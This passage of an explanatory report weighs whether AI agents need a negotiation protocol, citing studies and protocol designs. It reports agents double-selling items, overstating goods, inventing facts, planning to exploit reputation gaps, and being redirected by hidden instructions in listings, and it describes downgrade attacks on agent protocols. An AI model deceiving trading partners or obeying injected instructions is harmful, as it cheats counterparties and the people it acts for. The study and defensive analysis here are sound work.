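The budget has the same weakness as the rule on hiring. The $5 is a ceiling, and the draft has no term for the actual price. If R's minimum were $6, the rule would still return $5, and R would again have to recognize the problem and refuse. If R would accept $3, it has little reason to say so, because it has read in F's manifest that F can pay $5. F's company would do better to agree on a price list with R's owner beforehand and use the ceiling only to stop accidents.

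Suppose the treasurer changes F's limit on hiring to "fresh handshake required" and F tries again. R may now hire S after a separate handshake, and it can offer all six markets. But that handshake is between R and S, so F's company will learn S's name only if R passes on or publishes the receipt.

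## Whether agents need a negotiation protocol

F and R exchanged six messages and ended up without a briefing, so it is fair to ask whether agents need a negotiation protocol at all. Somoza argues that they do, because discovery settles where R is and who runs it, MCP and A2A settle how to talk to it, and nothing settles what F and R may do together or what evidence will remain. Written out as premises, the case is roughly this:

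1. Agents will meet other agents whose skills and limits they don't know.
2. A published description and a policy set by one side leave some terms open, such as what R may keep, whether it may hire S, how F can monitor the work, and what happens if F cancels.
3. Only an exchange that both sides can verify settles those terms.
4. Agents therefore need a protocol for such an exchange.

The first premise is still largely a forecast. Public agent cards are very rare, and F's own company picked R. Unfamiliar agents are more likely to enter lower down the chain, as S did.

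The second premise is only partly true, because one side can publish many of its terms. According to Google Cloud, an A2A card can mark an extension as required, and a client must then comply with it. R's owner could publish its retention period and cancellation fee this way, and F could accept them or go elsewhere. ATN, Somoza's own protocol, is also incomplete, since it has rules for combining two agents' terms on retention and on hiring others but none specifically for monitoring or cancellation.

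The third premise is the weakest. If R's owner signs its published terms and F signs a request containing the terms' cryptographic fingerprint, both firms can later prove what they agreed to, and no negotiation is needed. An ordinary contract would also give them this proof. And no exchange of messages can show F that R deleted F's question. Somoza aims to make violations expensive and discoverable, but a copy on R's server might never be discovered.

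This leaves a narrower case for a protocol between agents that don't know each other, have something to trade and may later need proof of what they agreed.

### Fixed policy and published terms

Most online services already deal with strangers on fixed terms. F's company could write a policy, R's owner could publish an offer, and ordinary software could check whether the two are compatible.

MCP's removal of its opening handshake doesn't support this approach. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, companies that ran many copies of a server under the old design had to send each client back to the same copy or share session records between copies. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the change also cites stored state as the reason MCP was difficult to run at scale. These are good reasons to avoid keeping an agreement in a server's memory, but agents may still need one.

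Agents can instead include the agreement in their requests. According to *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), MCP requires tamper protection for state that a server gives a client to send back if that state affects authorization. The server would still need to establish who had agreed to the terms, because the client information in each request describes the client but doesn't authenticate it.

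A better argument for keeping descriptions simple comes from the service ontologies of the 2000s, such as OWL-S. Mittal recalls that they required so much formality that they never caught on at scale. ATN could have the same trouble, since two agents can agree on a capability only if they define it the same way.

Fixed terms do prevent some deals. F, for example, didn't get the briefing because of its ban on hiring. R's owner could have avoided this by publishing two packages, one with five markets and no other agents, and one with six markets and S named as a supplier, so that F only had to choose between them.

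A menu works well as long as it is short. With five terms and four options for each, a complete menu has 4⁵ = 1,024 packages. Software could search all of them if both sides revealed how much they valued each option, but R's owner has little reason to reveal its lowest price.

### Free conversation between language models

Language models can also bargain in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent got a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel, without human involvement or a predefined negotiation protocol. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the fairness of the deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favored neither side.

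These conditions were easy because the traders were colleagues, the median price was $12, and buyers saw the goods when they collected them. F can't inspect a promise to delete its question in the same way. The agents also made things up, including one that claimed to have just moved house.

Anthropic secretly ran two other versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. A company with a weaker negotiating agent might therefore overpay for years without noticing. A protocol with counter-offers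 wouldn't fix this by itself, because the model would still decide what to offer.

Agents also make promises they can't keep. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each, with one of five models controlling 20 of them. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. Targets and deadlines led every model to do this more often. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4 percent of the tested sellers' agreed sales were completed even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated. That share rose to 33.4 percent when the sellers were instructed to exploit other traders, and GPT-5.4's share under those instructions was 55.5 percent.

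The simulated platform deliberately doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so better marketplace software could prevent much of the double selling. Signed agreements between pairs of agents could not prevent it, because each buyer would hold a valid receipt for the same phone. Likewise, R could sign agreements with ten customers for the same half-hour of work. To guard against this, F's company would need either a record shared among R's customers or a penalty for late delivery.

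Some agents consider cheating without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed the reasoning of seller agents in a market that relied on reputation alone. It detected an intention to exploit the early rounds, when buyers had little feedback, at a rate of 43.4 percent. The rates were 23.2 percent for exploiting differences in value between transactions and 16.2 percent for exploiting delays in reputation. These figures measure intentions, so actual cheating may be less common.

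Buying agents can also be manipulated. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), assistant agents ordered from simulated restaurants and contractors, some of which had manipulative descriptions. Hidden instructions often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two small open models. Fake awards and reviews also won some extra payments from these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. All these models are at least a year old, and current ones probably resist manipulation better.

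Every model in that study chose the first offer it received 60 to 100 percent of the time. This is harmless if the offers are equally good, but an agent that doesn't wait for the others can't know that. A protocol could help by setting a bidding deadline, as Contract Net does, and having software hold all the offers until then and show them to F together. The list should be short, because long ones made the agents choose worse. With 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

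### Knowing whom to trust without reaching agreement

Agents that negotiate repeatedly can learn who is trustworthy, but they don't necessarily use that knowledge well. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate public projects such as a drone delivery scheme. Each project had five issues with four options each, making 1,024 possible packages. Every agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total it should accept. The agents had at most 15 rounds to find a package that won four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for the talks to fail.

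In every game, at least seven packages were acceptable to all four honest agents, and those four could pass a package without the saboteur's vote. The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and the researchers ran ten such sequences for each condition. After each game, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness and carried only these scores into the next game.

The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments. Yet having the scores didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. It helped only when the agents also received instructions on how to use them, and then mainly for Grok. These are Grok's results with one hard bargainer among the four honest agents:

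| How the agents rated one another | Agreements with scores only | Same scores plus instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A formula applied to the good and bad acts the model counted | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| A fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| The model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Without any scores, Grok reached agreement in 45.5 percent of games. Instructions combined with random scores didn't help significantly, so the agents needed both accurate scores and instructions. With two hard bargainers, adding instructions to the same scores gained only 3.5 to 8 percentage points, which could be chance.

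In most failures, an honest agent proposed a package that suited every honest agent, but one hard bargainer held out for more and voted against it, as did the saboteur. These bargainers usually knew who the saboteur was, but they recognized in only 0.8 percent of cases that the saboteur's presence made their own vote decisive.

The gap between trust and agreement may be smaller for other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5 percent of games without any trust scores. But a high agreement rate can include bad deals. GPT-5.4-Mini with its reasoning switched off agreed in 99.5 percent of games, but in about two-thirds of the games an agent accepted a deal below its own minimum.

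Voting among five parties is different from a deal between F and R, but F's company still shouldn't expect a good trust score for R to improve F's bargaining automatically. The company would do better to state how F may act on a score, for example by accepting a reasonable offer from a reliable supplier without holding out for the best possible price.

### Agora and formats agreed on demand

Agora is a compromise between a fixed protocol and free conversation. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, designed it so that agents use ordinary language for rare requests and agree on a format once a request becomes common. In their first demonstration, a tour company's agent repeatedly asks a weather agent for forecasts:

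1. The agents begin in plain English, and each exchange costs about $0.020 in model calls.
2. They negotiate a format in which the request contains a place and a date, and the reply contains the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather.
3. They write this down as a protocol document, a plain-text description that other agents can identify by its cryptographic fingerprint.
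4. Each agent's model writes a short program to handle the format. From then on, the programs exchange the data without calling a model.

Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, so the agents save money from the third forecast on. In a larger demonstration with 100 agents and 1,000 requests, Agora cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 for natural language alone. Model prices have changed since 2024, but agents still save money by not calling a model for every routine request.

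Agents can also reuse documents written by others. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that this works between agents that have never interacted and requires no central authority. Reuse could help with the vocabulary problem in ATN, because agents could agree on a definition of a briefing without waiting for a public registry. A definition with a separate field for the country would also have prevented the confusion over Georgia.

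Agora doesn't determine what R may do. A document could include fields for retention and hiring, but the company would still have to decide which values F may accept and enforce those limits elsewhere.

Protocol documents also create a security problem, because F's model would read text from a stranger and perhaps write a program from it. The fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the text, but the text could still be unsafe. F's company would therefore need to isolate the model and the program or have someone approve each document, which would make a system meant to run without people less convenient.

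### A fixed ceiling with negotiable terms beneath it

A more basic objection is that authority shouldn't be negotiable at all. If R can persuade F to trade access to the ledger for a discount, negotiation gives R a new way to manipulate F.

The best reply is to divide the terms in two. The company sets a ceiling in advance, which software outside the model enforces, and the agents may settle only what lies beneath it. F's company might divide them like this:

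| Matter | Set by the company | Left to F and R |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The archive and market data, read-only | Which of the two R uses |
| Information | Regions and industries, never exact amounts | Which markets F names |
| Retention | 30 days at most | A shorter period |
| Other agents | Only ones whose work R's owner guarantees | Whether R hires any |
| Price | $5 at most | The actual price |
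| Cancellation | F may always cancel | A fee of up to $1 |

If R's lowest price is $3, F can overpay by at most $2 for a briefing, however persuasive R is. The company should therefore set each limit at a level it could tolerate if F negotiated badly every time. Software should do the checking, because GPT-5.4-Mini accepted deals below a minimum stated in its instructions.

Separate limits can still permit a bad combination. The company might accept R keeping the question for 30 days or sharing it with S, but not both. ATN's rules combine the terms one at a time, so they would allow both. The company would need to list such combinations as forbidden, as it does for pairs of actions in composition closure.

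Software can also do much of the bargaining. Suppose the treasurer values each market at $1 and each minute of waiting at minus 2.5 cents. R offers six markets in 30 minutes for $5, or four markets in 15 minutes for $3. The first offer is worth $6 − $0.75 − $5 = $0.25 and the second is worth $4 − $0.375 − $3 = $0.625, so F should take the second. R can't change this result by arguing, although it can still lie about what it will deliver. The hard part is getting the treasurer to put a number on each term, and for an unusual request a model's judgement may be the only basis for a decision.

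### What negotiating gives away

Asking an agent what it can do may also expose its weak points. Somoza warns that a handshake can reveal the purpose of the work and who authorized it. The optional evidence about an agent's software can include its exact model version, which an attacker can use to look for injections that work against that model.

ATN's rule for numerical limits also leaks information. Because the lower limit applies, R can claim a limit of $100 and the result is F's limit, which R would learn even if it had never seen F's published terms. The company can publish a lower limit than its real one and raise it for particular tasks, at the risk of losing some deals.

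Somoza also suggests showing only the documents a task requires. R may ask for more, and if F declines, the handshake fails. This seems reasonable, and free conversation may be worse, as Unit 42's demonstration showed. With fixed fields, the company can at least review in advance what F will disclose.

### Downgrade attacks

An attacker can also interfere with the negotiation itself. Suppose F and R both support a new version of a protocol that blocks replayed messages and an old version that doesn't:

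1. F sends R a list with both versions.
2. An attacker between them deletes the new version from the list.
3. R sees only the old version and accepts it.
4. F assumes that R can't do any better, and they continue with the old version.

This is a downgrade attack. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, suffered several, in which attackers pushed browsers and servers into using encryption weak enough to break. *DCeption* (2026) demonstrated a similar attack on electric car charging, intercepting the version list that a car sent to a charger and replacing it with a single option. The charger accepted it, although both devices normally used a different version. The version an attacker chooses must have a useful flaw, but it doesn't have to be an older one.

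To fix this, the two sides check that they saw the same messages. In TLS 1.3, the server signs a summary of the handshake so far, and both sides then confirm the record with keys they just established. If an attacker has shortened the browser's list, the server's signature covers the shortened list, so the browser detects the mismatch and stops. The signature must be strong, since an attacker who can forge it can also forge the record.

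The repair works against outsiders but not against a dishonest R, which can truthfully confirm that it received both versions and still choose the old one. F's company therefore also needs to include a minimum version in the fixed limits.

ATN adopts the repair by requiring R to include F's list of versions in its signed offer, so F can compare it with what it sent. Somoza doesn't expressly require F to make the comparison, and a careless developer could omit it. The final receipt contains fingerprints of both agents' documents, so an altered limit would show up too. In ACNBP, as Huang and colleagues describe it, the agents exchange versions and security settings before they have an encrypted channel, so the signatures on those early messages have to protect the choice.

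The more widely used protocols, A2A and MCP, offer less protection. TLS usually protects their messages on each connection, but a gateway or directory that decrypts them could still alter the options. A2A lets R's owner sign the agent card, which lists the supported versions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, F checks the signature with a key from an address given in the signature. F must also check that this address belongs to R's owner, or an attacker could alter the card and sign it with a different key.

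*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes an attack on AP2, the payments extension to A2A, that happens before there is anything to sign. The attacker answers a shopping agent's search with an unverified card. The card identifies the extension by an address one character different from the real one, and points to a service that supports only AP2's first version. Comparing the address exactly with a stored one would stop the attack. Otherwise, the shopping agent loses the newer version's protection against replay, and every later signature check still succeeds.

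For MCP, *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes that a client remember which servers have presented signed credentials and warn the user if the credentials disappear. This can't protect the first contact, and users may ignore the warning. *OpenAgenet* is stricter and requires agents to refuse to connect if they have no safe version in common. F's company should follow the stricter rule, because a missing briefing is a much smaller problem than an unprotected payment.

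### When the overhead is worth it

Small tasks don't justify much negotiation. Tomašev and colleagues draw on transaction cost economics, which attributes the existence of firms partly to the cost of negotiating with outsiders and monitoring them. They add that monitoring an AI agent on a critical task could cost so much that a person would be cheaper.

Somoza replies that one handshake can cover many requests. A session between two firms can last up to a week, and the agents can renew it with one exchange of messages. But Somoza advises against ATN for work that takes less time than the handshake, so F shouldn't negotiate over a single exchange rate.

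The larger cost is probably paying people to write the definitions, set the limits and test the software. If this work costs F's company €4,000 and the protocol saves an average of €2 per briefing in disputes and bad terms, the company breaks even after 2,000 briefings. With one supplier and ten briefings a week, that takes nearly four years, and a contract with a short menu of packages would be the better choice. With 20 suppliers and ten briefings a week from each, it takes ten weeks, provided they all use the same definitions. If R hires a different scraper for every country it covers, R's owner may have more use for a negotiation protocol than F's company does.
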